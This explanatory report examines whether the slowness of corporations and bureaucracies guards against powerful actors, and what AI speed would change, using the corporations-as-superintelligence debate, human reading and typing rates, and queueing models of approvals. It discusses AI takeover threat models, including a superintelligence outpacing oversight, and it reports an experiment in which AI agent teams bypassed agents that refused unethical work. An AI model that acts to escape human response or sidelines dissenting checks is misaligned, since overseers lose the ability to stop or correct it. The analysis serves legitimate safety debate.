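# Decision Speed in Organizations and What Faster AI Would Change

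## Why does the slowness of organizations matter in the debate about AI?

Firms, ministries and armies usually take longer to decide something than any one of their members would. A proposal sits in an inbox, goes to a meeting, comes back with comments and then waits for a manager's approval. Researchers in management, public administration and military studies study what causes this delay and what harm it does. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat the delay as a safeguard, because when a powerful organization moves slowly, its rivals, its regulators and the public have time to notice what it is doing and stop it. If these writers are right, an AI system with the power of a large organization and little of the delay would be harder to stop than companies and governments have been.

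This argument is part of the debate over existential risk from AI, which is about whether AI systems more capable than people could pursue goals that people do not share and take control of the future. People brought corporations into that debate as a counterexample.

### Corporations as a counterexample

Corporations seek money and influence, can do intellectual work that no single person could, and have goals, chiefly profit, that differ from humanity's. They have existed for centuries without taking over the world, so perhaps superhuman AI would not either. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, called the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots very small and noted that people already share the planet with artificial agents that own property, sign contracts and stand trial. An early forum post, *Intelligence explosion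 in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, made a similar argument, based on the fact that economists model organizations as having preferences. The AI safety researcher Luke Muehlhauser had already heard the idea and objected that organizations are less versatile than human beings.

People who want to alarm others also use this comparison. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 blog post, likens the profit-seeking firm to a badly specified AI because profit tracked human welfare closely for a long time without being the same thing, and the two may now be diverging.

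Whether organizations are superhuman is partly an empirical question. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys seven experiments on group performance. Groups beat individuals in most of them, including at mazes and word puzzles. In a 1932 study, the groups' advantage came mostly from solving problems more often, and members rejected one another's wrong suggestions. But in a 1952 study of the game of twenty questions, larger groups did no better than smaller ones. The experiments make it plausible that a firm outperforms its members, but they tested small groups on short puzzles, so they provide little evidence about the size of a firm's advantage.

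Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives the most careful version of the counterexample in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. She first sets out the standard argument: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals; those goals will probably be bad for people, because acceptable goals are hard to find and hard to instil; and together, such systems could take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually accumulating resources. She then rewrites the argument with corporations in place of AI systems, and most of it remains plausible. A firm that aims only at revenue, for example, can prosper for a time before it seriously damages the society around it. Yet hardly anyone expects corporations to end humanity, so the argument as it stands proves too much.

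Grace anticipates the reply that corporations differ from AI in some way that keeps them safe. She mentions three possible differences: corporations consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent; they are not smart enough; and they are not coherent enough. She says anyone who relies on such a difference must include it in the argument about AI. If the difference is coherence, for example, the argument has to start from systems that are superhuman, goal-directed and much more coherent than a company, and its defenders need evidence that AI systems will be that coherent. Grace does not list speed, but anyone who adds it has to show both that slowness is what keeps corporations in check and that AI will not be slow.

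Grace also takes organizations seriously as a comparison for AI because she thinks most human power comes from many people sharing discoveries and coordinating, and little from individual brilliance. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. On this view, an AI system somewhat smarter than one person would be far from matching a society. Grace still concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

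The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used the comparison differently in a BuzzFeed article, arguing that runaway capitalism is the real danger to civilization. He suggested that technology billionaires who fear a ruthless superintelligence are imagining unchecked capitalism in disguise. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replies that a resemblance between two things is no evidence that one of them is imaginary. Fusion plants resemble stars, for example, but that is no reason to think they will never exist. Alexander accepts the resemblance, and classes corporations and future AI together as non-human optimizers, processes that push towards one objective and disregard most of what people value. Several commenters protested that Chiang was writing about capitalism and had not claimed that AI was safe. Either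 way, Alexander's reply does not affect Grace's argument. She uses corporations as a case to which the premises of the AI argument already seem to apply, and asks why the conclusion does not follow.

The economist Brad DeLong widens the comparison in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025). He calls markets, bureaucracies, democracies, ideologies and professions "slow-AI" systems because they process information and coordinate millions of people by rules that no single participant controls. (A reader of Alexander's post mentions that the novelist Charles Stross had used "slow AI" for corporations.) DeLong thinks language models may be new in their pace, since the systems that people now build are fast, adaptive and potentially autonomous. He doesn't ask how much our ability to live with the older systems depended on their slowness.

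### Which kind of superintelligence could a corporation be?

The common reply to all this relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the quality of its thinking, so it can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice.

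Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence suit different work. *Superintelligence 5*, Grace's notes on the chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom adds that any of the three could eventually build the other two, so their differences matter most in the short run.

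Of the forms of superintelligence, corporations come closest to the collective one, according to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers. They can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such work can be divided into parts that one person can do. But they lack speed, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and quality, since ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity, which Einstein did. They also fall short of the collective form in Bostrom's sense, which requires a system much more powerful than existing human groups. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) had already excluded companies and the scientific community from its definition of superintelligence, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific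 community.

Some definitions of superintelligence rule out the slogan that corporations are superintelligences. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. This definition does less to weaken Grace's argument, which concerns systems only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. A large company meets that standard on at least some tasks.

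Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), rates corporations as strongly superhuman on work that can be divided among many people. Boeing, for example, can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. On work that can't be divided, a corporation performs at about the level of its best member. If a company the size of Microsoft had needed to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than field its strongest player. Similarly, Garry Kasparov beat a crowd of online opponents at chess. A corporation also thinks no faster than its staff, "since speed does not parallelize", and its competitors, trading partners and governments move at the same pace because they consist of people too. A superintelligence might think and act faster than people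 or corporations could react.

This is the clearest statement of the speed reply, and it argues from how minds and firms work, without measurements. It also shows why the history of corporations cannot settle the matter alone. A few of the differences Arbital lists between corporations and imagined superintelligences involve speed. Others include the superintelligence's ability to make perfectly cooperative copies and its real motive to kill all opposition. Any of these differences could explain whatever good behavior corporations have shown.

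The strongest rival to slowness as an explanation of what restrains corporations is that they are made up of people. Arbital notes that executives can be personally prosecuted and disgraced, and that even a tobacco company's staff might balk at a plan that would kill them along with everyone else. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, rejects the analogy between corporations and AI because people can trace a corporation's decisions back to human agents and shareholders. An experiment in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) suggests what might change in an organization without people. Teams of ethics-aligned AI agents did consultancy and software tasks, and on average they scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents did. When some agents refused to contribute to a proposal, others stopped emailing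 them and passed the work among themselves. The experiment included no human teams, so it doesn't show whether human colleagues would have held out better. Still, the restraint that human members provide does not depend on time, so if it is the main thing keeping corporations in check, slowness matters little.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that human law has dealt for centuries with harm from corporations and governments, which have superhuman capabilities of their own, but that it was not designed for computational systems with superhuman speed, scale and intelligence.

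### What "slow" means

"Slow" can refer to several quantities that can change independently. Suppose a company makes electric heaters, and complaints about overheating begin to arrive on 1 March. An engineer needs twenty minutes to read one, and the company's fifty engineers together close 600 complaint files a week. A safety committee that meets monthly discusses the complaints on 29 March and decides to sell the remaining stock without telling anyone about the overheating.

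| Term | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working speed | How fast one worker, human or machine, takes in information and produces output | Three files an hour |
| Throughput | How much work a group completes per unit of time, whatever the delay on each item | 600 files a week |
| Decision latency | The time from the moment someone could have noticed a matter to the moment of a decision on it | 28 days |
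| Response time | The time others need to detect an action, decide what to do about it and do it | Ten weeks, if a regulator takes three to notice the sell-off, five to decide and two to clear the shops |

If the company hires fifty more engineers, its throughput may double, but each engineer reads no faster and the committee still meets on 29 March. An organization can therefore do a great deal of work and still react slowly to any one event.

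Whether a response comes in time depends on how fast the action is. If the company needs twelve weeks to sell its stock, the regulator in the example acts with two weeks to spare. If the company needs only three, it sells the last heater before the regulator has done anything beyond noticing the problem. That sale is the point of no return, after which others can no longer undo or block the action.

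Both sides repeat a cycle of observing a change, deciding how to respond and acting. The idea comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military theorist. In his briefings on warfare, he described a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and argued that the side with the faster loop can leave its opponent reacting to a situation that has already passed.

An organization can also decide in advance. Grace, in her notes on Bostrom, imagines someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can step in as quickly as any individual would, because the company has already put a person and a procedure in place. Planning that response may have taken months or years. Decision latency can thus be close to zero for events the organization foresaw, and the delay comes when something happens for which nobody wrote a procedure.

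### The claim in three steps

With these terms the safeguard argument comes down to three steps:

1. Organizations are slow because people are slow.
2. Their slowness gives others time to respond.
3. AI would remove that slowness.

Records would support the idea that organizations are slow because people are slow if they showed that most of the time between a question and a decision goes to people reading, writing, talking and sleeping. Records showing that a file mostly sits in a queue, or waits for a monthly meeting or a legally required consultation period, would count against it. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a committee may meet monthly because its members have so much else to read. Structure could matter as well. *The UFAI among us*, an early forum post whose title refers to "unfriendly AI", describes corporations as good at passing information down a hierarchy and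 poor at passing it up, and faster staff would not obviously fix that. The best test would be a case in which people worked much faster while the procedure stayed the same.

The claim that slowness is a protection would be supported by cases where a rival, a court or a regulator stopped a powerful organization but would have been too late if the organization had moved faster, and by cases where a fast organization did get away. The claim would be weaker if slow organizations regularly do lasting harm in full view. DeLong's examples of the harm that slow systems can do include the bureaucratic machinery of the Holocaust. Quiet Babylon remarks that the American left and right agree that money has corrupted politics and that neither seems able to do much about it, so time to react evidently does not guarantee a reaction. The claim would also be weaker if the restraints that work need no reaction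 time, such as employees who refuse an order or directors who fear prison.

Evidence that AI is removing the delay would be AI systems that do the reading, drafting and checking behind decisions many times faster than people and about as well, along with organizations that decide sooner once they use them. A faster assistant whose work then waits two weeks for a signature would be poor evidence. If AI has little room to improve on people in many fields, Grace expects a brief golden age of science, with very fast progress only where thinking was the main bottleneck. She doubts that thinking was the main bottleneck in medicine. Responders may also get the same systems. Both sides would then speed up, and the regulator might keep its two weeks, or at least a few hours in proportion to the faster pace.

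The cause of delay matters more in some kinds of organization than in others. If a company gives its staff AI tools but keeps its committees, any delay caused by the committees will remain. But Genewein and colleagues count large collectives of AI agents among four possible routes to superintelligence. Such a collective would have no staff to wait for, and it would hold monthly meetings only if someone outside it required them.

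## How fast can a person read, write, talk and stay alert?

If organizations are slow because people are slow, individual speeds should account for much of the delay. Psychologists have measured several of these speeds, mostly in students and volunteers doing short, easy tasks. The results are best treated as minimum times, because an official reading a report carefully will seldom finish sooner than a student reading the same number of words for pleasure.

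### Reading

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, and most read it at between 175 and 300. Fiction, which uses shorter words, averages 260. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) calculated these averages from 190 studies, published between 1901 and 2019, of 18,573 adults reading ordinary text for comprehension or fun. Psychologists had long put the normal speed at 300 words a minute. Brysbaert traced that figure to a few influential sources, including a much-copied table of ten readers who were probably undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

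Most of the participants were university students. In one study that also tested people from outside the university, the students read 248 words a minute and the others 218. Many tests lasted only a minute or two, but Brysbaert found that people read no faster on short tests than on long ones. In the longest test, employees of Eastman Kodak read for 80 minutes under each of five conditions.

Brysbaert left out studies of proofreading and of studying a text for facts, which are closer to what a lawyer or a safety inspector does. Carver had earlier estimated 200 words a minute for people preparing for a multiple-choice test and 138 for people memorizing a text, against 450 for skimming. Carver thought that readers shift between five distinct speeds. Brysbaert found no evidence for distinct speeds beyond the difference between reading a text and scanning it, so Carver's numbers are rough guides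 at best.

Training does not increase reading speed much. The eyes stop four or five times a second and take in seven or eight letters at each stop, which by one rough calculation allows about 280 words a minute. A review of speed reading that Brysbaert cites concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

### Writing and talking

Writing is much slower than reading, even when the writer is only copying text. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, asked visitors to a typing-test website to copy 15 English sentences. The 168,960 people in the final sample averaged 52 words a minute. The fastest tenth typed above about 78 and the slowest tenth below about 26. The participants were mostly young people interested in their own typing. Some 72 percent had taken a typing course, but they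 typed only about five words a minute faster than the rest. Palin, Feit and colleagues, in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, ran a similar test on phones with 37,370 volunteers, who averaged 36 words a minute.

In the keyboard test, people read and memorized each sentence before typing it, and were timed only from the first keypress to the last. Dhakal and colleagues chose copying because it separates finger movement from composing, editing and proofreading. These omissions are serious if the results are used to estimate how long it takes to write something at work.

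People talk faster than they type. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words a minute, so an hour of continuous talk comes to roughly 9,600 words, which a listener could have read in 40 minutes. Listeners can also follow faster speech. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, comprehension stays high up to about 275 words a minute. Only one person can usefully speak at a time, so ten people who share an hour-long meeting equally get six minutes each, enough for fewer than 1,000 words. But they can get answers to their questions immediately.

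The language people speak makes little difference to how fast they convey information. Coupé and colleagues (2019) found that speech carries about 39 bits a second in each of 17 languages. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains that languages spoken with more syllables a second carry fewer bits in each syllable. *Professional or Amateur?* gives an average of around six syllables a second, which works out at six or seven bits a syllable. However, *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* reports that people speaking a second language talk more slowly and also say less with each syllable, so an international body whose staff mostly work in a second language probably loses some time in every discussion.

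### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) compared reading, typing, games and feats of memory and concluded that human behavior conveys about 10 bits of information a second. They estimated how many different actions a person could take in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task, and converted that number into bits.

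Their main example is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character settles only about one yes-or-no question. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated this by having people guess the next letter of a text, and *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) still uses his estimate as a benchmark. The calculation is then:

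2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

Ten bits correspond to 2^10, or about 1,000, possibilities. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister described this as the number of different letter strings the typist could produce in the next second. By the same calculation, the average typist in Dhakal and colleagues' study produces a little over 4 bits a second.

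Finger speed does not seem to be the limit, because rates are also low in tasks that give the hands little to do. Zheng and Meister describe a competitor who inspected a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits during the inspection, or 11.8 bits a second. In a memory contest, the record holder learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, which is about 5 bits a second. Their table also lists higher rates, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects, so "about 10" describes an order of magnitude.

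The same table lists speech at 39 bits a second, although Zheng and Meister put listening to English at 13. Much of the gap probably comes from the method. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) explains that nobody knows the true probability of each next sound or word, so researchers predict it with a statistical model and measure how much uncertainty remains. A model that uses more context generally predicts better and so finds fewer bits in the same recording. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives 39 bits a second for speech at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words.

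Critics have mostly questioned what the measure covers. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the total vastly higher. He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter in an office. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), Jiang points out that the measure counts a cube solver's choice of which face to turn but not the finger control needed to turn it. He also leaves open whether the brain forms plans faster than behavior reveals.

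His remarks on language apply more directly to organizations. A short sentence can convey a great deal between people who share a history and a situation, because it only has to update what both already know. A manager who has followed a project for years may need only one sentence from a colleague, while a newcomer needs the whole file. People can therefore make decisions quickly despite low bit rates, provided that the right people already know the background.

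The bit rate doesn't measure how long a judgment takes. Approving or rejecting a proposal is a one-bit choice that anyone can state in a moment, and the time goes into finding out which answer is right. People pursue one train of thought at a time, a finding Zheng and Meister discuss that matters more here than the figure of 10 bits per second. When two tasks compete, the second has to wait, and even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another. An official with five files on the desk works through them in sequence.

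Brain implants would probably not raise these speeds much. Elon Musk has described his company Neuralink as a way around the slowness of typing, but Zheng and Meister predict that with an implant he would still communicate at about 10 bits a second and could use a telephone instead. Jiang expects real gains from better implants, especially for people with damaged nerves or muscles, but expects those gains to shrink as the number of electrodes grows, because the user still has to form each intention and confirm it.

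### The working week

A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, or 24 percent. A file that arrives at five o'clock on Friday afternoon sits unopened for 64 hours, until nine on Monday. People work longer in an emergency, but an adult who sleeps seven or eight hours a night is awake for only about 115 hours a week, and some of those hours go to meals, travel and family. People who give up sleep to work longer react more slowly, lose concentration and often misjudge how impaired they are, which is particularly dangerous when they have to make a decision.

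Because no one can stay alert around the clock, hospitals and power-grid control rooms work in shifts. Filling one post at all hours takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week each, not counting cover for illness and holidays. A company with offices eight time zones apart can do something similar without night work if each office passes its files west at the end of its day.

Every handover takes some time and loses some knowledge. If the person going home types a 1,000-word note for the next one, the note takes 19 minutes to type and four to read at the measured speeds, about 5 percent of an eight-hour shift. The note will leave things out, such as a suspicion that the writer checked and dismissed, or the hesitation in a supplier's voice on the phone, and the next person cannot easily ask about them because the writer is asleep. Relays like this work better for monitoring a power grid, where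 a page can describe the present state, than for making one difficult judgment about a long document. If each new reader must know the full document, they may spend most of the shift reading what the last reader has already read.

### A 60,000-word report

Take a report of 60,000 words, about the length of a short book. The measured speeds give these times for one person who never pauses:

| Activity | Words a minute | Hours |
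| --- | --- | --- |
| Skimming (Carver's estimate) | 450 | 2.2 |
| Silent reading (Brysbaert) | 238 | 4.2 |
| Studying for a test (Carver's estimate) | 200 | 5.0 |
| Reading aloud (Brysbaert) | 183 | 5.5 |
| Copying on a keyboard (Dhakal and colleagues) | 52 | 19.2 |
| Copying on a phone (Palin and colleagues) | 36 | 27.6 |

The typing times are somewhat too low because typing researchers count every five characters, including spaces, as a word, while an English word has about five letters and a space. By that count the report is 72,000 words long, and copying it on a keyboard takes about 23 hours.

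If ten people must read and approve the report, the reading takes 42 person-hours in total. They could finish in 4.2 hours by reading at the same time, but if each one starts only after the previous one has signed, the reading takes slightly more than a 40-hour week, not counting the time the report waits between readers.

Reading a report at work can take more or less time than laboratory reading speeds suggest. An approver may have to compare a figure with the one in last year's report, look up a clause or work out whether an omission is deliberate, all between phone calls and other files. Someone who can spare an hour a day needs a working week to read the report once. But many approvers never read the whole report. A 1,000-word summary takes each of them about four minutes, or 42 minutes for all ten. The organization then decides much sooner, but it relies on whoever wrote the summary.

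The laboratory figure is an even worse guide to how long writing takes. A copyist could type the report in about three working days, so doubling everyone's typing speed would save a day or two. But a team may need months to produce the report, because its members have to gather the facts, argue about what they mean and redraft whatever a colleague objects to.

Approval may also take a long time. If the ten approvers take three months in total, their reading, done one after another, takes up about one of those thirteen weeks.

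## Where does the time go between a question and a decision?

The ten approvers who took three months over a report spent about one week of that time reading. In offices that process routine files, staff may work on a file for a far smaller share of the time it takes. The management consultant Michael Hammer wrote in *Reengineering Work* (1990) that one insurer estimated a policy application spent 22 days in the company and people worked on it for 17 minutes. That is less than 0.2 percent of the time, even counting only eight hours a day. Hammer was urging firms to redesign their procedures, and he does not name the insurer, so the figure is probably an extreme case.

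### Working time and waiting time

Researchers who study office procedures call the time from the start of a case to its end the cycle time. They divide it into processing time, when somebody is working on the case, and waiting time. *How Will My Business Process Unfold*, a 2025 paper on predicting how cases will proceed, starts from the premise that waiting often makes up most of the cycle time in processes where people do the work.

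Office software usually stores the time at which each step of a case starts and ends. Lashkevich, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *Why am I Waiting*, used such records to find when each step could have begun and when it did begin. Their tool then assigns every part of the gap to one of five causes, which the heater company from the first section can illustrate:

| Cause of waiting | Meaning | At the heater company |
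| --- | --- | --- |
| Batching | Someone collects similar files to handle them together | Complaints pile up for the monthly safety committee |
| Resource contention | The person is busy with files that arrived earlier | An engineer is still reading last week's complaints |
| Prioritization | The person handles files that arrived later first | The engineer turns to an urgent recall |
| Unavailability | The person is off duty | A complaint arrives on Friday evening |
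| Outside factors | Any other cause | A supplier has not sent its test results |

If the engineers read faster, they would finish both the earlier files and the urgent ones sooner, so contention and prioritization would cause shorter delays. Delays from batching and outside factors would stay the same. Waiting for people who are off duty also comes from a human limit, but the remedy is a night shift or a machine, not faster reading.

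When two causes of delay overlap, the tool counts only one, and it checks for batching first. If a file sits through a weekend while a batch is still filling, the tool counts the weekend as batching delay. A firm using it to find out whether its people or its rules were slow would therefore get a result somewhat biased towards the rules.

At Mutual Benefit Life, an American insurer that Hammer describes, an application went through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people. This typically took 5 to 25 days, most of which went on passing information between departments. The company then gave each application to one case manager, who handled it from receipt until the policy was issued and consulted a senior underwriter or a doctor only in difficult cases. The average time fell to between two and five days. The case managers also had new software that helped people with limited experience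 make sound decisions, so fewer handovers may explain only part of the gain.

More recently, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues recorded how 7,137 workers at 66 large firms used Microsoft's office software (*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, 2025). Regular Word users took nearly eight days on average to get a document from creation to completion, or 12 days if a colleague also worked on it. They spent 1.6 hours a week in Word and finished about three documents every four weeks. That is roughly two hours in Word per document, or about 1 percent of the eight days. The share of the eight days spent working on the document is higher, because this figure leaves out colleagues' editing and any research or thinking done elsewhere.

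### How long a file waits for a busy reviewer

Little's law relates the amount of work an office has in hand to the time each item takes:

items in the system = arrival rate × time in the system

If a legal department receives 20 contracts a week and has 60 open on average, a contract spends an average of three weeks there. A manager can work this out by dividing 60 by 20, without tracking individual contracts.

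The law follows from counting the same total in two ways. Suppose the department starts and ends a 50-week year with no contracts in hand. A thousand contracts arrive, and each stays three weeks on average, which makes 3,000 contract-weeks. Spread over 50 weeks, that is an average of 60 contracts in hand. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* explains that the relationship is numerically exact over a finite period like this one. Third Bit's *Little's Law* (2026) notes that over the long run it requires only a stable system, in which the backlog does not keep growing. The contracts can arrive irregularly, and several lawyers can share them and take them in any order.

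Little's law cannot predict the wait unless someone already knows the size of the backlog. A standard model of a single reviewer can, but it needs stronger assumptions. Files arrive at random moments, independently of one another, and the reviewer takes them in order. Review times vary in such a way that the time already spent on a file gives no clue to how much remains. The reviewer's utilization, the share of available time that reviews take up, is below 100 percent, and the system has run long enough to settle down. The result then takes four steps:

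1. A new file finds, on average, the usual number of files in the system, including the one under review.
2. Each of them needs one average review time, and then the new file needs its own. So time in the system = items in the system × review time + review time.
3. By Little's law, items in the system = arrival rate × time in the system.
4. The arrival rate times the review time is the utilization. So time in the system = utilization × time in the system + review time, which rearranges to:

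average time in the system = review time ÷ (1 − utilization)

For a review that takes one hour on average, the formula gives these times in working hours:

| Utilization | Time in the system | Of which waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 95% | 20 | 19 |
| 99% | 100 | 99 |

A reviewer who goes from 90 to 95 percent utilization does about 6 percent more work, but each file takes twice as long, including the wait. In this model, the share of a file's total time spent under review equals the share of the reviewer's time spent idle. Managers who try to keep every reviewer fully occupied therefore cause long waits.

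Most of the waiting comes from irregular arrivals and review times. If a file arrived every 67 minutes and each review took exactly an hour, the reviewer would be 90 percent busy but no file would wait. If arrivals stayed random but every review took exactly an hour, the average wait at 90 percent would be four and a half hours instead of nine.

By the same formula, the insurer's staff would have to be busy about 99.8 percent of the time for 17 minutes of work to take 22 working days. That is hard to believe, so much of the delay probably came from batching or from short files waiting behind long ones.

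### Five approvers and a committee

Suppose a proposal needs five approvers in a row, and each needs an average of one hour to review it. Under the model's assumptions, files also leave each reviewer at random moments. The formula therefore applies to every approver, provided that a file that takes one approver a long time is no more likely to take the next one a long time. At 90 percent utilization, each stage takes an average of 10 working hours, so five hours of work take 50, more than a working week. At 50 percent, the whole chain takes 10 hours.

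A proposal that must also go to a weekly committee waits half a week on average, or 20 working hours, if it arrives at a random time. If members want the papers two days before the meeting, the average wait grows by two days. Sending a proposal back for changes adds at least another week.

The table shows the average time for the chain in working hours, not counting the committee's discussion. It includes two cases in which every approver works twice as fast:

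| Case | Five approvers | With the weekly committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% utilization | 50 | 70 |
| 50% utilization | 10 | 30 |
| From 90%, review times halved, same number of files | 4.5 | 24.5 |
| From 90%, review times halved, twice as many files | 25 | 45 |

When approvers review the same number of files twice as fast, their part of the process takes one-eleventh as long, because the queues shrink too. Slow reading may therefore cause the delay even when a file spends most of its time in a queue. But the whole process, including the committee, still takes about a third as long as before, and four-fifths of that remaining time is spent waiting for the meeting. Much of the gain also disappears if the number of files doubles, as it might if AI agents write the proposals.

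These averages describe routine business and are a poor guide to how fast a firm could carry out a plan its leaders badly wanted. If the chief executive tells all five approvers to drop everything else, the proposal gets through them in about five hours, and the committee can meet by telephone that evening. Other files wait longer as a result.

A randomized trial by Dillon and colleagues gives some idea of what happens when people work faster but procedures stay the same. Between September 2023 and October 2024, half of the workers received Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Before the trial, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on email, and regular use of Copilot cut this by 3.6 hours. But people had taken 16.4 hours on average to reply to an email, and regular users replied only about half an hour sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the delay therefore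 seems to have come from something other than the time needed to handle each email, perhaps from when people chose to reply.

Time in video meetings, 5.2 hours a week, did not change significantly either. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a report on an earlier stage of the trial, found that as many firms had significant falls in meeting time as had significant rises. Regular users did finish documents with several authors about three days sooner, a saving of 25 percent. Microsoft was testing its own product. The median participant had only one close colleague who also had Copilot, so the trial does not show what would happen if every approver in a chain sped up at once.

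### Meetings and managers' calendars

Many decisions wait until a senior person has time. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School studied how 27 chief executives spent their time between 2006 and 2018. The executives had all attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives, and their companies had average revenue of $13.1 billion, according to Fortune (2018). For 13 weeks, assistants recorded each executive's time, day and night, in 15-minute blocks. Each executive then checked the record, according to MGMA, an association of medical practice managers.

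*12-Year Study of CEO Schedules* (Moore, 2018) reports that the executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week and attended 37 meetings, which took up about 72 percent of their working time. That is 45 hours of meetings, which leaves about 17 hours for reading, writing and everything else. According to BloombergQuint, most of the meetings lasted an hour or less, and 55 percent of meeting time was with their own company's senior executives. The executives spent about 36 percent of their time reacting to events, so a matter that seems urgent can evidently reach them quickly.

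Porter and Nohria measured how chief executives spent their time but did not measure how long matters waited for them. Still, a calendar this full leaves little slack. In *Time check* (2019), an interview by the Spanish business school IESE, Nohria said new chief executives are tempted to schedule every minute, and advised them to leave some time free to talk to people and notice what is going on. The queueing formula gives another reason to leave time free. If it applied to an executive's calendar, filling 95 percent of the week instead of 80 percent would make each matter take four times as long to resolve.

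Ordinary employees have fewer meetings but receive many messages. Microsoft analyzed anonymized records from its office software up to February 2025, excluding customers in education and the European Union. The average worker received 117 emails a day and 153 messages on Teams, its chat and meeting program. At 30 seconds each, these would take two and a quarter hours. According to Microsoft's note on methods, the fifth of users who receive the most messages and invitations are interrupted every two minutes, though the company presents this figure as applying to employees in general.

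Microsoft reports that 57 percent of meetings are calls without a calendar invitation, though its note on methods gives 60 percent and again refers to the heaviest users. Even if the share is lower for most people, many conversations evidently do not have to wait for a free slot in everyone's calendar. But nearly a third of meetings now span several time zones. If two offices have no working hours in common, a question one asks in the afternoon usually gets its answer the next day.

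ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) uses newer data on 163,638 employees at 1,111 companies. It reports that collaboration rose by 34 percent and that the average stretch of focused work lasted 13 minutes and 7 seconds, 9 percent less than in 2023. ActivTrak sells software for measuring how employees work. At the silent reading speeds in the previous section, a person could read about 3,100 words in one such stretch and would need about 19 stretches to read the 60,000-word report.

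ActivTrak also compared the activity of 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they began to use AI. Time spent on email rose by 104 percent and time spent on chat by 145 percent, which seems to contradict the randomized trial by Dillon and colleagues. The trial is better evidence of the tool's effect, because its control group shows what would have happened without it, and ActivTrak describes no such group. The increases are also hard to reconcile with ActivTrak's finding that the average workday became nine minutes shorter between 2023 and 2025. People may have started to use AI when their workload was growing, or the software may have recorded more of their work in the later period.

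### What approvals are for

Companies have reasons to accept these delays. A second reader may catch a mistake, a signature makes clear who is responsible for the decision, and a department that has agreed to a plan is less likely to obstruct it later.

An approval meant to catch mistakes is worthwhile if it saves more than the approver's time and the delay cost. Suppose one purchase in 50 contains a mistake that would cost $20,000, and an approver always catches it. The check then saves an average of $400 per purchase. If it takes an hour of the approver's time, at $60, it is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than $340. At 90 percent utilization the approval takes ten working hours, so each hour of delay must cost less than $34. At 50 percent it takes two hours, so the limit is $170 an hour. A check that is worthwhile when the approver has time to spare can therefore be wasteful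 when the approver is overloaded.

Each additional approver usually catches fewer mistakes than the one before. If each catches 80 percent of the mistakes that reach them, then out of 100 mistakes the first approver stops 80, the second 16 and the third about three. The fourth and fifth together stop fewer than one, yet each adds as much delay as the first. Approvers will do better than this if they look for different problems, as a lawyer and an accountant might, and worse if they assume that someone else has read the file carefully.

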